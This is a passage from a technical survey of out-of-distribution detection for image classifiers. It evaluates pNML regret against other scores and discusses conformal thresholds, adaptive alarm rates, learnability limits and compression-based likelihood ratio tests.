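Bibas and colleagues label their results "Gram+pNML", "ODIN+pNML" and so on, but they give no rule for combining two scores. For maximum probability, the regret appears to replace the original score, since they describe that column as the regret used with the standard network. They describe the Energy column as the regret used with the network trained with the Energy method.

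Gram is harder to interpret because it is a score and doesn't change the network. Bibas and colleagues plot the regret against the Gram score for DenseNet, with CIFAR-100 as the training set and cropped LSUN images as the OOD set, and mark the best threshold for each. At these thresholds, the regret detected 473 LSUN images that Gram missed, and Gram detected 76 that the regret missed. Gram alone wrongly flagged 1,205 of the 10,000 in-distribution images, and the combination wrongly flagged 891. Flagging an image whenever either score passed its threshold could not produce fewer false alarms than Gram alone at the same threshold, so the combination must work in some other way. Reproducing these results requires the code that Bibas and colleagues released.

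Detectors that combine the regret with ODIN, OECC or Energy still need OOD images, because all three methods use them. The largest gain in the paper's abstract, 15.6 points of AUROC, is over Energy, which the paper says uses OOD images in training. The claim that the method needs no extra data is true of the regret on a standard network. The largest gains there came from noise images that maximum probability ranked as more familiar than real photographs.

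Adding the regret didn't always improve detection at a practical threshold. With ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, ODIN alone detected 45.4% of iSUN images, while ODIN combined with the regret detected 44.1%, although the AUROC rose from 85.6 to 87.6. Gram and OECC had little room to improve where their AUROC was already above 99.

### How demanding the test sets were

Uniform or Gaussian noise makes up the OOD set in 18 of the 74 pairings. Noise is a useful sanity check, as the ResNet-34 result shows, but a high score on it is weak evidence that a detector will flag unfamiliar photographs. Another 17 pairings use large photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. Shrinking can leave artifacts such as jagged or overly smooth edges, and a detector may respond to these rather than to the picture's content.

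The results allow a rough check, because LSUN and Tiny ImageNet each appear in a shrunken version and a cropped one. With DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the regret's AUROC was 25.8 points higher than maximum probability's on both shrunken sets, compared with 13.0 points on cropped LSUN and 19.5 on cropped Tiny ImageNet. The regret beat Energy by 13.8 and 15.6 points on the shrunken sets, but on the cropped sets it was 0.4 points worse for LSUN and 7.6 points better for Tiny ImageNet. With ResNet-34, the gains were also larger on the shrunken versions, but only by about a point. The largest gains therefore came on the images most open to doubt about artifacts, though this doesn't prove that artifacts caused the difference, since a small crop shows only part of a scene and so differs in content too.

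The pairings with ImageNet-30 have a similar weakness in the other direction. Bibas and colleagues resized all images to 254 × 254 pixels, which enlarged the CIFAR and SVHN images about eightfold in each dimension. A detector could pick them out by their blur alone. With the regret, the AUROC was above 99 in all but one of these tests. The exception was CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, where the AUROC was 92.15 both with and without the regret. This may be a copying error, because the corresponding value for CIFAR-10 is 99.79.

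A high AUROC can mean that the detector flags objects the classifier already knows. Tiny ImageNet contains cats, dogs and cars, which are also CIFAR-10 classes. With DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the regret had an AUROC of 98.8 on the shrunken Tiny ImageNet images, so it must have ranked many images of these familiar classes as unusual. That is correct if the aim is to detect images from a different source, but less useful for detecting objects the classifier has never learned.

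The obvious way to separate these two aims is to train on CIFAR-10 and test on CIFAR-100, or the reverse. Both sets contain small photographs in the same style but with different classes, so a detector gets little help from differences in image processing. Bibas and colleagues used both as OOD data for networks trained on SVHN and ImageNet-30, but reported no results pairing one with the other. Their 2021 tests therefore do not show how well the regret detects new classes in otherwise similar images.

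Later test sets have problems too. Müller and Hein point out that most of the OOD sets in OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark, contain some in-distribution images. Correctly treating such an image as familiar counts as an error, so contamination can make a good detector look worse. They therefore report NINCO separately. Scaling helped the Mahalanobis detector more there, reducing the average share missed from 53.8% to 42.9%.

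### Tests by other researchers

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) is the most informative independent test. It compares 22 scores, including pNML regret, on VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and on a vision transformer pretrained on other data and then fine-tuned. The training sets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broader classes, and Tiny ImageNet.

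They sort the OOD sets into near, mid and far groups by their distance from the training images, as measured by CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common space. They mainly measure how many failures a detector accepts as it becomes less strict. For each setting, they report a top group of scores that their statistical test can't distinguish from the best one, so pNML has no single rank.

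| Distance from training images | Leading scores on VGG-13 | Leading scores on the fine-tuned transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy, maximum logit, NNGuide | No single winner; pNML is one of six scores in the top groups |
| Mid | CTM, fDBD, Energy | Kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, Residual, ViM |

On the transformer, pNML is among the leading scores for near and far OOD data but not for mid-distance data, where kernel PCA reconstruction error is in the top group for three of the four training sets. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier don't name pNML among the winners on VGG-13. The leading scores for distant data on that network use the angle between an embedding and the class averages (CTM), the distance to the decision boundary (fDBD) or the nearest training embeddings (NNGuide).

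They explain the differences by *neural collapse*, in which a network late in training tends to cluster each class's embeddings tightly around their average and align its last-layer weights with those averages. Collapse was strong in VGG-13 and weak in the fine-tuned transformers. Scores based on class averages and boundaries did better with strong collapse, while Residual and ViM, which measure the part of an embedding outside the main directions of the training data, did better with weak collapse. The regret also depends on rarely used directions, which may be why it is in the far group with Residual and ViM on transformers. This is a correlation across networks, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier don't claim that collapse causes the differences.

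When the less important directions were removed from each embedding before scoring, pNML joined two more top groups on the convolutional networks. One possible reason is that the inverted matrix gives great weight to directions with tiny eigenvalues, so a little noise in those directions can distort the score. This filter is worth trying when using pNML on a convolutional network.

The benchmark uses only small images. Its OOD sets are iSUN, shrunken and cropped LSUN images, SVHN, photographs of places and photographs of textures, several of which appeared in the 2021 tests. It also doesn't pair CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100. But it is a fairer comparison for pNML than the 2021 tests, because its makers had no stake in the method and tuned every detector only on in-distribution data.

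pNML did less well in a test on medical images. In *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a classifier for two common types of lung cancer and tested whether 40 existing detectors, including pNML, could recognize slides of other cancers or slides with a different stain. Their own method, ZIO, compares a slide with one example slide and a text description for each cancer type. It had a higher average AUROC over 13 OOD sets than any of the 40. The average for pNML appears only in a plot, but it was not among the five highest of the existing detectors.

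The setup may have hurt pNML's performance. Kahya and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on embeddings from a large pathology model, so the 40 detectors could use only the information that the ResNet-18 preserved. ZIO used the original embeddings directly. Even a simplified version of ZIO, with one example slide per class and no text, beat the Mahalanobis detector on most of the individual OOD sets with detailed results. This suggests that the extra network lost useful information, which would also hurt a regret computed from its last layer. The result is still relevant to anyone adding a classifier to a pretrained model, since they would face the same loss.

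Based on these tests, pNML is a reasonable candidate for a fine-tuned vision transformer, as are Residual and ViM. Energy, CTM and fDBD are better first choices for a convolutional network trained from scratch, and none of the tests supports using pNML as the default for every network.

### Signs that the score is failing

The most serious failure is a confident error on an unfamiliar input. Suppose an input points in an unusual direction, with t = 0.09, but the classifier gives one of two classes a probability of 0.999. The regret is then only 0.0009 nats. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the same embedding would have a regret of 0.021 nats. A network that is very confident about almost everything brings the regret close to zero for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Ranking the inputs by t alone can reveal this problem. If some have a high t but a low regret, the classifier's confidence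 is keeping them from being flagged.

The opposite failure is a false alarm on a familiar input near a boundary between classes. An ordinary image with t = 0.01 and class probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 has a regret of 0.0035, about four times that of the confident error above. Any threshold low enough to catch that error would also flag this image. If most of the flagged inputs are ordinary but ambiguous, the score is mainly measuring the classifier's uncertainty between classes. Such flags may still help find predictions that a person should check, but they are poor evidence that the source of the data has changed.

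The network can also map an unfamiliar image to a familiar embedding. If an animal classifier represents an unknown species exactly as it represents a horse, then t and the class probabilities are the same as for a horse, and so is the regret. No score based only on the last layer can detect this. Comparing the regret with the score from a detector that uses earlier layers, such as Gram, may reveal the mismatch.

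A quick check before deployment is to score synthetic images, such as noise and plain colours. The ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100 would have failed this check, because it missed 86% of Gaussian noise images. A model that passes may still miss real scenes, as DenseNet caught all the noise images but only 66% of the cropped LSUN scenes.

Bibas and colleagues also suggest using the regret for active learning, where a learner chooses which unlabelled inputs a person should label next. The same failures would matter there. If the unlabelled pool contains noise or irrelevant images, many of them may have a high regret, and the learner would request labels that don't help it learn the task. An input on which the classifier is confidently wrong could have a low regret, so the learner might never choose it, even though its label would be among the most useful.

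## Setting the alarm threshold, and the limits on any detector

A detector based on pNML regret needs a threshold, but the theory behind the regret doesn't provide one. Bibas and colleagues call the regret "theoretically justified for OOD detection" because the individual setting requires no knowledge of where a test input comes from. But the pNML theorem is about the log loss of a prediction, not the errors a detector makes.

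### What the pNML theorem leaves out

The theorem limits how far pNML's loss at one input can exceed the genie's, but not how often familiar inputs have high regret (false alarms) or unfamiliar ones have low regret (missed detections). With a class of coins, for example, pNML is minimax but has the same regret at every test input, so any threshold flags all inputs or none, and the AUROC is 50%.

The theorem also takes the worst case over the classifier's labels. If an animal classifier receives a photograph of a species it has no label for, the loss that the theorem bounds is undefined.

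The adversary in the theorem picks the label of an input that is already fixed, but an attacker trying to evade a detector picks the input. The attacker might, for example, alter an image until the classifier is confident about it, which lowers the regret. Suppose this produces the same confident error as in the earlier example, with t = 0.09, class probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, and a regret of 0.0009 nats. If the less likely label is the true one, pNML and the genie both lose 6.3 nats, so the theorem holds even though the detector accepts an input whose prediction is badly wrong.

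### A threshold from held-out data

To control false alarms, the analyst can set aside n in-distribution inputs that played no part in training. These form the *calibration set*. If a test input has score s, its *conformal p-value* is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{calibration scores} \ge s\}}{n+1}.$$

If 12 of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the test score, p = 13/1000, or 0.013. A detector that flags inputs with p-values up to 0.05 would flag this input, but one with a cutoff of 0.01 would not. The stricter detector flags exactly those inputs that score above the tenth-highest calibration score. *ConfHit* (2026) gives the same formula with the inequality reversed, because low scores are the unusual ones in its setup.

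The guarantee requires the calibration inputs and a familiar test input to be *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one source have this property. Under exchangeability, the test score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores, so it lands in the top ten with probability 1%. Ties can only raise a p-value, so they cannot add false alarms, and the stricter detector's false-alarm rate is at most 1%.

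This argument works for any score, including a useless one. If the detector gave each input a random number as its score, it would still have a 1% false-alarm rate, but it would catch only 1% of OOD inputs. A conformal threshold controls the false-alarm rate, while the share of OOD inputs the detector catches depends on the quality of the score.

A small calibration set can push the false-alarm rate below its target. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) gives a lower limit on this rate when there are no tied scores. For a 1% target and n calibration inputs, the limit is 0.01(n + 1) rounded down to a whole number, then divided by n + 1. With 250 calibration inputs, this is 2/251, or about 0.8%. With fewer than 99, no p-value can be as low as 0.01, so the detector never flags anything.

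Exchangeability can fail in ordinary use. An analyst who calibrates on training images will usually get scores that are too low, because the classifier is more confident about images it was trained on and their embeddings helped to build the correlation matrix. New in-distribution images then cause too many alarms. Exchangeability also fails when an analyst calibrates on frames from a few videos and tests on a new one, because frames from the same video resemble each other. In both cases the formula still returns a p-value, and the analyst can't tell from that value that the guarantee has failed.

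The 1% false-alarm rate is also an average over possible calibration sets, and the analyst has only one. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) warns that an unlucky set can make the p-values systematically invalid for everyone who relies on it. If the scores are independent draws without ties, about one in 15 calibration sets of 999 inputs gives a true false-alarm rate above 1.5%. With 99 inputs, about one set in 20 gives a rate above 3%.

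To address this, the paper constructs p-values that are valid with high probability for the particular calibration set in use. A simple way to get this kind of guarantee at a single threshold is to flag only scores above the fifth-highest of the 999 calibration scores. This keeps the actual false-alarm rate at or below 1% for about 97% of calibration sets. The average false-alarm rate falls to 0.5%, but the detector misses more OOD inputs.

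### Why most alarms can be false

A p-value of 0.013 does not mean that the input has a 1.3% chance of being familiar. That chance also depends on how common OOD inputs are. Suppose a detector has a 1% false-alarm rate and catches 80% of OOD inputs, and 1 input in 1,000 is OOD. Out of 100,000 inputs:

| | Number of inputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OOD | 100 | 80 |
| In-distribution | 99,900 | 999 |
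| Total | 100,000 | 1,079 |

Only 80 of the 1,079 alarms, about 7%, are correct. If 1 input in 10 were OOD, about 90% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

For half of the alarms to be correct at the lower base rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.08% with no loss of detection. Setting a threshold for that rate requires at least 1,249 calibration inputs, and raising the threshold that far would usually lower the detection rate.

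The training data contain no information about the share of OOD inputs, as Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. The AUROC does not depend on that share either, so an operator cannot work out from a benchmark result how many alarms will be right. The operator needs to estimate the share another way, such as by manually checking a random sample of inputs.

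### Holding the alarm rate on an arbitrary sequence

A calibration set goes out of date when the familiar source drifts. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) proposes a method whose long-run guarantee needs no assumption about the data. The paper develops the method for prediction sets, which are sets of labels meant to contain the true label at a chosen rate, but the proof also works for a detector's flags.

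Let α be the share of inputs the detector should flag, and let $f_t$ be 1 if it flags input t and 0 if it doesn't. The detector flags input t when its p-value is at most $\alpha_t$, and then updates this level:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - f_t).$$

The step size γ is a small positive number. Each flag lowers the level, which makes the next flag harder to trigger. Each unflagged input raises the level slightly.

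The proof starts by showing that the level cannot drift far. If $\alpha_t$ is below 0, the detector flags nothing, so the level rises. If it is above 1, the detector flags everything, so the level falls. No single step is larger than γ, so a level that starts between 0 and 1 always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T inputs gives

$$\alpha_{T+1} = \alpha_1 + \gamma\Big(\alpha T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t\Big),$$

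and rearranging gives the guarantee:

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

With α and $\alpha_1$ both 1%, γ = 0.005 and 100,000 inputs, the share of flagged inputs is within 0.2 percentage points of 1% on every sequence. The proof doesn't use probability, so this is an individual-sequence guarantee, like the regret bounds for exponential weighting.

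The guarantee seriously limits how many OOD inputs a detector can flag. Because the level never falls below −γ, the detector can raise at most $\alpha T + (\alpha_1 + \gamma)/\gamma$ flags. In the example, it can flag at most 103 of the 10,000 inputs, even if all of them are OOD.

Suppose a new camera makes every image score higher than all 999 calibration scores, so every p-value is 0.001. A fixed threshold at 1% would flag every image. The adaptive detector flags the first two images, passes the next 18, flags the 21st, and from then on flags one image in every 100. If the analyst also refreshes the calibration set with recent images, the detector soon treats the new camera's images as normal.

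Absorbing a shift suits the problem Gibbs and Candès studied. They predicted ranges for the volatility of stock prices, aiming to contain the true value 90% of the time. During the 2008 financial crisis, ranges with a fixed level missed the true value for Fannie Mae, a US mortgage company, far more than 10% of the time, while the adaptive ranges contained it close to 90% of the time. A forecaster wants the ranges to widen in a crisis, but an operator who wants to be alerted to a new camera does not want the detector to adapt to it.

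The guarantee also applies to the share of all inputs that the detector flags, not to the false-alarm rate, which counts only familiar inputs. If someone could determine afterwards which inputs were familiar, the detector could update its level on those alone, and the guarantee would then apply to the false-alarm rate. This would require checking unflagged inputs too. Neither version guarantees that the detector will flag unfamiliar inputs, and a rule that ignored the scores and flagged every hundredth input would satisfy the guarantee. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes adaptive conformal inference as having a weaker guarantee that holds on average over the stream.

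The value of γ determines how quickly the detector adapts. With γ = 0.05, a single flag would lower the level from 0.01 to about −0.04 and switch the detector off for about 80 inputs. The method suits an operator whose reviewers can handle only a fixed number of alarms. That operator should also keep the original fixed threshold running alongside it, or at least record $\alpha_t$, because a level that stays near zero is a sign that the inputs have changed.

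### A source that the detector never flags

Every detector that judges inputs one at a time misses a large class of distribution shifts. Let P be the in-distribution source and A the region of inputs that the detector accepts. With a 1% false-alarm rate, A has probability 0.99 under P. Let B be a part of A with probability 0.001 under P, and let Q be the source that draws from P and discards everything outside B.

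Every input from Q lies in A, so the detector never flags one. Yet B has probability 1 under Q and 0.001 under P, a difference of 0.999 out of a maximum of 1. We can bring the difference as close to 1 as we like by choosing a smaller B, provided no single input has much probability under P. For example, if a camera in a nature reserve gets stuck pointing at one grazing horse, every picture it sends is still an ordinary picture of an animal, even though the distribution of its pictures has changed almost completely.

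An analyst who knew B in advance could easily catch this Q by flagging all of B, which would add only 0.1 percentage points to the false-alarm rate. But there are many regions like B. If we divide the inputs into 1,000 regions with probability 0.001 each, restricting P to each region gives 1,000 sources whose average is P. The detector's average catch rate across these sources therefore equals its false-alarm rate of 1%. A better score can change which sources the detector catches, but not this average.

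The proof assumes that the detector tests each input on its own. Under P, five inputs in a row from B have a probability of $10^{-15}$, so a method that uses the whole stream, such as a test martingale, can detect the stuck camera even though each picture looks normal.

In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove that, for almost any score, some different source produces inputs with the same distribution of scores as familiar ones. The detection rate then equals the false-alarm rate at every threshold, so the AUROC is 50%.

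In one of their examples, familiar inputs are points from a two-dimensional Gaussian centred at the origin, and the detector flags points with low density. The density depends only on a point's distance from the origin. A second source moves each point onto the diagonal line where both coordinates are equal, keeping its distance from the origin the same. The detector therefore cannot distinguish the two sources, even though it uses the exact density of the familiar source and the Gaussian has zero probability of producing a point exactly on that line.

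Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures seen in practice to slight errors in the models that ordinary testing hardly reveals, rather than to this theorem. They were trying to explain why image models trained on CIFAR-10 give higher probability to the house numbers in SVHN than to CIFAR-10's own animals and vehicles. Suppose a familiar source has a million equally likely images, and a model moves 1% of the probability to 10,000 images that the source never produces. Each of those 10,000 images then has a higher probability than any familiar image, but the average log loss on familiar images rises by only 0.01 nats, from 13.82 to 13.83.

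They also retrained a model of clothing images to give low probability to handwritten digits. Its AUROC for detecting the digits rose from 10% to 100%, and it still fit the clothing images nearly as well. The model could therefore represent the difference, but it learned this from examples of the digits, which an analyst facing an unknown source would not have.

### When detection is learnable

In these proofs, the choice of unfamiliar source depends on the detector. A fairer test might fix a set of possible pairs of familiar and unfamiliar sources, then check whether any algorithm can learn from familiar data alone to tell the sources in each pair apart. Fang and colleagues, extending a 2022 conference paper, call detection *learnable* if a single algorithm approaches, for every pair in the set, the lowest error available to its class of detectors as the training data grow.

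Their first impossibility theorem allows all pairs of familiar and OOD sources, including those that overlap. Suppose 10% of familiar inputs and 50% of OOD inputs fall in a region where the two overlap. If 1% of all inputs are OOD, accepting the region causes errors on 0.5% of inputs and flagging it causes errors on 9.9%. If 90% are OOD, accepting it causes errors on 45% and flagging it causes errors on 1%. The right choice depends on the OOD share, which can't be learned from the training data because they are the same in both cases.

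Fang and colleagues show that, even when the sources do not overlap, detection with ordinary neural networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the number of possible 32 × 32 colour images has about 7,400 digits, so the condition is of little practical help. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

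Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They confirm that non-overlap alone does not suffice, even under a weaker definition of learning that sets no advance limit on the number of training examples. But they prove that detection is learnable in this weaker sense if the sources do not overlap and one further condition holds:

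- the two sources are always at least some known distance τ apart;
- one of the sources has a sufficiently smooth density;
- the familiar source has a density and fills a convex region, one without holes or dents.

Their method accepts an input only if no OOD source consistent with the assumptions and the training data could have produced it. With a known distance τ, it accepts every input within τ of a training example. The detector then never misses an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill the familiar region.

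Filling that region can take a very large training set. If familiar inputs have ten features and are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, and τ is 0.1, the detector needs almost four billion examples before its false-alarm rate can fall to 1%. An embedding with hundreds of features would need far more unless familiar inputs occupied only a thin part of the space. The theorem explains why geometric separation makes detection possible, but the number of examples required may still be impractical.

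All of these conditions exclude the stuck camera, because its pictures can also come from the familiar source. The conditions suit an analyst who wants to detect new kinds of object. Detecting a change in the mix of familiar objects requires analyzing many inputs together.

### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that better scores will not fix detectors built on ordinary classifiers. A classifier trained to separate cats from dogs learns features that help with that task, and those features need not distinguish either animal from an aeroplane. Scores based on the features measure whether an input's representation is unusual, while scores based on output probabilities measure whether the classifier is uncertain which known label to choose. Neither type of score measures whether the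 input came from a different source.

They support this with several experiments:

- They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 54%.
- On 14 ImageNet models, detectors based on output probabilities or related scores missed over 60% of OOD images on average, at a threshold that passed 95% of familiar ones.
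- Familiar photographs that show several objects made the classifiers unsure. Detectors separated these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%.
- A language model that classified familiar sentence pairs with 96% accuracy missed over 90% of the pairs from two other data sets.

Li and colleagues also tried to measure the error that no feature-based detector could avoid. They trained a linear classifier on features from both familiar and OOD images, although a real detector would have no OOD images to train on. Even with features from a very large pretrained model, its AUROC on a hard test set was below 95%. They treat the remaining error as irreducible, but the experiment does not show this, because a non-linear classifier might separate the same features better. Their evidence on choosing features is stronger. Keeping only the most useful feature directions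 raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by over 10 points on average, but the best directions for one OOD set made detection worse on others.

Li and colleagues do not discuss pNML, but both objections apply to the last-layer regret. The earlier examples of an unknown species with a horse's embedding and a familiar but ambiguous image show this.

Another of their objections is weaker against pNML. They point out that uncertainty about a model's parameters vanishes as familiar data accumulate, so a detector that relies on it should get worse with more data. The regret does shrink as data accumulate. If the embeddings and class probabilities stay the same, ten times as much training data makes s about ten times smaller. But this happens for familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike, so their ranking hardly changes as long as t is small for both. A fixed cut-off on the regret would stop working,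 but a conformal threshold recomputed from new calibration scores would shrink along with the regret.

Li and colleagues recommend first deciding whether the system should flag a changed input. A medical classifier that receives scans from a new hospital, for example, should ideally keep working. In their tests, training a network to be unsure about a collection of outliers helped it detect most kinds of new class but reduced its accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by over 10%. For detection, they consider adding an "anything else" class the most natural remedy, but this works only if its training examples resemble the inputs that later arrive.

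OOD detection is difficult because the odds that an input is OOD depend on its probability under the OOD source as well as under the familiar one. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs are numbers from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD inputs come from a Gaussian with mean 2 and the same variance. The best detector flags large numbers and has an AUROC of 92%. A detector that uses only the familiar source, flagging numbers with low density on either side of 0, has an AUROC of 86%. If the OOD mean is −2 instead, the AUROC of the detector that flags large numbers falls to 8%, while that of the density detector stays at 86%.

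## Flagging by code length and detecting a shift in a stream

The ideal detector would compare an input's probability under the unfamiliar source with its probability under the familiar one, but nobody knows the unfamiliar source in advance. A universal predictor can substitute for the unfamiliar source because it predicts any data nearly as well as the best model in its class.

### A ratio test and its false-alarm limit

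Let p be the model of normal data and q the universal predictor. The detector flags data x when

$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \ge \frac{1}{a},$$

where a is the highest false-alarm rate the operator will accept. In terms of code length, it flags x when the code based on q is at least log₂(1/a) bits shorter than the code based on p. For a = 1%, this is 6.6 bits.

If p is the true source of normal data, the average value of the ratio is

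$$\sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = \sum_x q(x) \le 1,$$

where the sums run over all x with p(x) > 0. Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity with an average of at most 1 reaches 1/a with probability at most a. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most a. The proof requires only that the probabilities q assigns add up to at most 1, so the limit holds whatever the alternative source is. A badly chosen q leads to missed detections, but it can't add false alarms beyond the limit.

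Suppose normal data consist of ten tosses of a fair coin, and q is the KT rule, which adds one half to each symbol's count. Ten heads have probability 0.176 under q and 1/1,024 under p, for a ratio of 180, so the detector flags them at a = 1%. With nine heads and one tail, the ratio is 9.5. The actual false-alarm rate is 0.2%, because only two of the 1,024 sequences, all heads and all tails, exceed the threshold.

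The analyst must fix q before seeing the data. If the numerator is the probability under whichever coin fits best in hindsight, the average ratio equals the Shtarkov sum. For ten tosses this sum is about 4.7, so the guaranteed limit weakens from 1% to 4.7%. Dividing that numerator by the Shtarkov sum gives the NML distribution and restores the 1% limit.

### Sequences that compress too well

*Data Discovery and Anomaly Detection Using Atypicality* (Høst-Madsen, Sabeti and Walton, 2017) defines a sequence as *atypical* if a code that adapts to the sequence describes it in fewer bits than the best code for typical sequences. The bit count must cover everything a decoder would need, including a marker to show that the adaptive code is in use. If the analyst expects one sequence in 1,000 to be atypical, the marker takes about 10 bits, and the rule is in effect the ratio test with a = 1/1,000.

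For a coin with a known probability p of heads, they flag a sequence of length l with a share $\hat p$ of heads when

$$l\, D(\hat p \,\|\, p) > \tau + \tfrac32 \log_2 l.$$

The left side is the number of bits saved by using the best-fitting coin instead of the normal one. On the right, ½ log₂ l is the regret for one unknown parameter, log₂ l approximates the number of bits needed to state the sequence's length, and τ accounts for the marker and a constant. With a fair coin and τ = 10, a sequence of 100 tosses needs at least 76 heads or 76 tails to be flagged, and a sequence of 1,000 needs at least 593 heads or 593 tails.

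These thresholds are strict because the method is also meant to search a long stream for unusual stretches of any length, and some of the many stretches will look odd by chance. For a fair coin, Høst-Madsen and colleagues prove that a sequence of length l is flagged with probability at most $2^{1-\tau}/l^{3/2}$, which is 1 in 512,000 for the 100 tosses above. They also bound the probability that any given toss belongs to a flagged stretch.

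The ratio test needs both codes. Under a fair coin, every sequence of a given length is equally probable, so a threshold on p alone can't distinguish a hundred heads from an ordinary sequence. Comparing only how well two sequences compress also fails, because a coin with a one-third chance of heads and one with a two-thirds chance both produce sequences that compress to 0.92 bits per toss. The code for the first coin needs 1.25 bits per toss on data from the second, and the ratio test detects that difference of a third of a bit.

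A flag does not prove that the source has changed, since a fair coin can produce a hundred heads in a row. Høst-Madsen and colleagues reply that a casino would want to investigate a very long winning streak whether or not the gambler had cheated.

### Images that are too easy to predict

Some image models assign a probability to every possible image, and a natural detector flags images with low probability. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, measured the failure mentioned earlier, in which models trained on CIFAR-10 give higher probability to SVHN's house numbers. A model called Glow needed an average of 3.46 bits to encode each of the 3,072 colour values in new CIFAR-10 images, but only 2.39 for the house numbers, a difference of about 3,300 bits per image. A Glow model trained on clothing encoded handwritten digits in fewer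 bits than clothing. Two other kinds of generative model gave the same result. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give higher probability to CIFAR-10.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, attribute the failure to simplicity. They averaged the pixels of random-noise images over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single colour, and the probability the model assigned them rose at every step. Across 12 data sets, the log-probability under models trained on CIFAR-10 had a correlation of −0.90 or stronger with the image's compressed file size.

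Their remedy is to subtract the length of the image file, under an ordinary lossless compressor, from the model's code length:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x).$$

A compressor that encodes x in L(x) bits defines a predictor with $q(x) = 2^{-L(x)}$, so S is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio q/p. (Serrà and colleagues divide both terms by the number of colour values, which doesn't affect the ranking.) A house number has a shorter code than CIFAR-10 images under the model, but the difference is even larger under the compressor, so its score is higher.

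The following table gives AUROCs in percent for two models trained on CIFAR-10, with FLIF as the compressor.

| Test images | Glow, probability alone | Glow, ratio | PixelCNN++, probability alone | PixelCNN++, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 100 | 0.2 | 100 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 8.3 | 95.0 | 8.3 | 92.9 |
| Traffic signs | 60.9 | 93.1 | 59.9 | 87.0 |
| Celebrity faces (CelebA) | 62.1 | 86.3 | 62.4 | 77.6 |
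| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3 | 71.6 | 64.2 | 58.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.2 | 73.6 | 52.6 | 53.5 |
| New CIFAR-10 images | 56.4 | 61.8 | 50.6 | 51.4 |

The correction fixes the worst failures but does little for photographs that resemble the training set. The last row shows that even the 73.6% for CIFAR-100 overstates how well the method detects a shift. Serrà and colleagues compared each test set with the model's training images, and even new CIFAR-10 images were distinguishable from those, with an AUROC of 61.8%. Part of the CIFAR-100 result may therefore reflect only that the model had not seen those images before. For the same reason, an operator should set the threshold from held-out images. The theoretical threshold of 6.6 bits assumes that the model is the true source, and it amounts to only 0.002 bits per colour value, far less than the model's likely errors.

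Results also depend on the compressor. With Glow trained on images of clothing, the AUROC for handwritten digits was 99.7% with FLIF, 84.1% with PNG and 49.3% with JPEG2000. Serrà and colleagues suggest running several compressors and keeping the shortest file. With these three, recording which one was used adds less than 2 bits. The evidence for their conclusion that larger models work better is doubtful. One of their tables lists an AUROC of 95.0% for the largest Glow model on house numbers with PNG, while another lists 78.7% for PNG and 95.0% for FLIF. If the second table is right, the apparent gain from size came from switching compressors.

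Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, instead proposed flagging inputs whose probability is unusually high or unusually low. They report success in several of the hard cases. When Serrà and colleagues scored images in pairs with this test, its AUROC was only 42% on house numbers. A simpler two-sided test on single images reached 84.5% on house numbers with Glow but 45.8% on faces, whose probabilities are close to those of CIFAR-10 images.

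Later work supports the role of simplicity. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes the problem as worst when the unfamiliar data are simpler than the training set. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) finds the same dependence on complexity in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. A complexity-corrected ratio for these models performed about as well as the best detectors based on generative models.

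### Checking a stream at every step

When data arrive one at a time, the ratio becomes a bettor's wealth. The bettor starts with 1 unit and multiplies it at each step by the probability q gave to the outcome, divided by the probability p gave it:

$$W_n = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{q(y_t \mid y^{t-1})}{p(y_t \mid y^{t-1})} = \frac{q(y^n)}{p(y^n)}.$$

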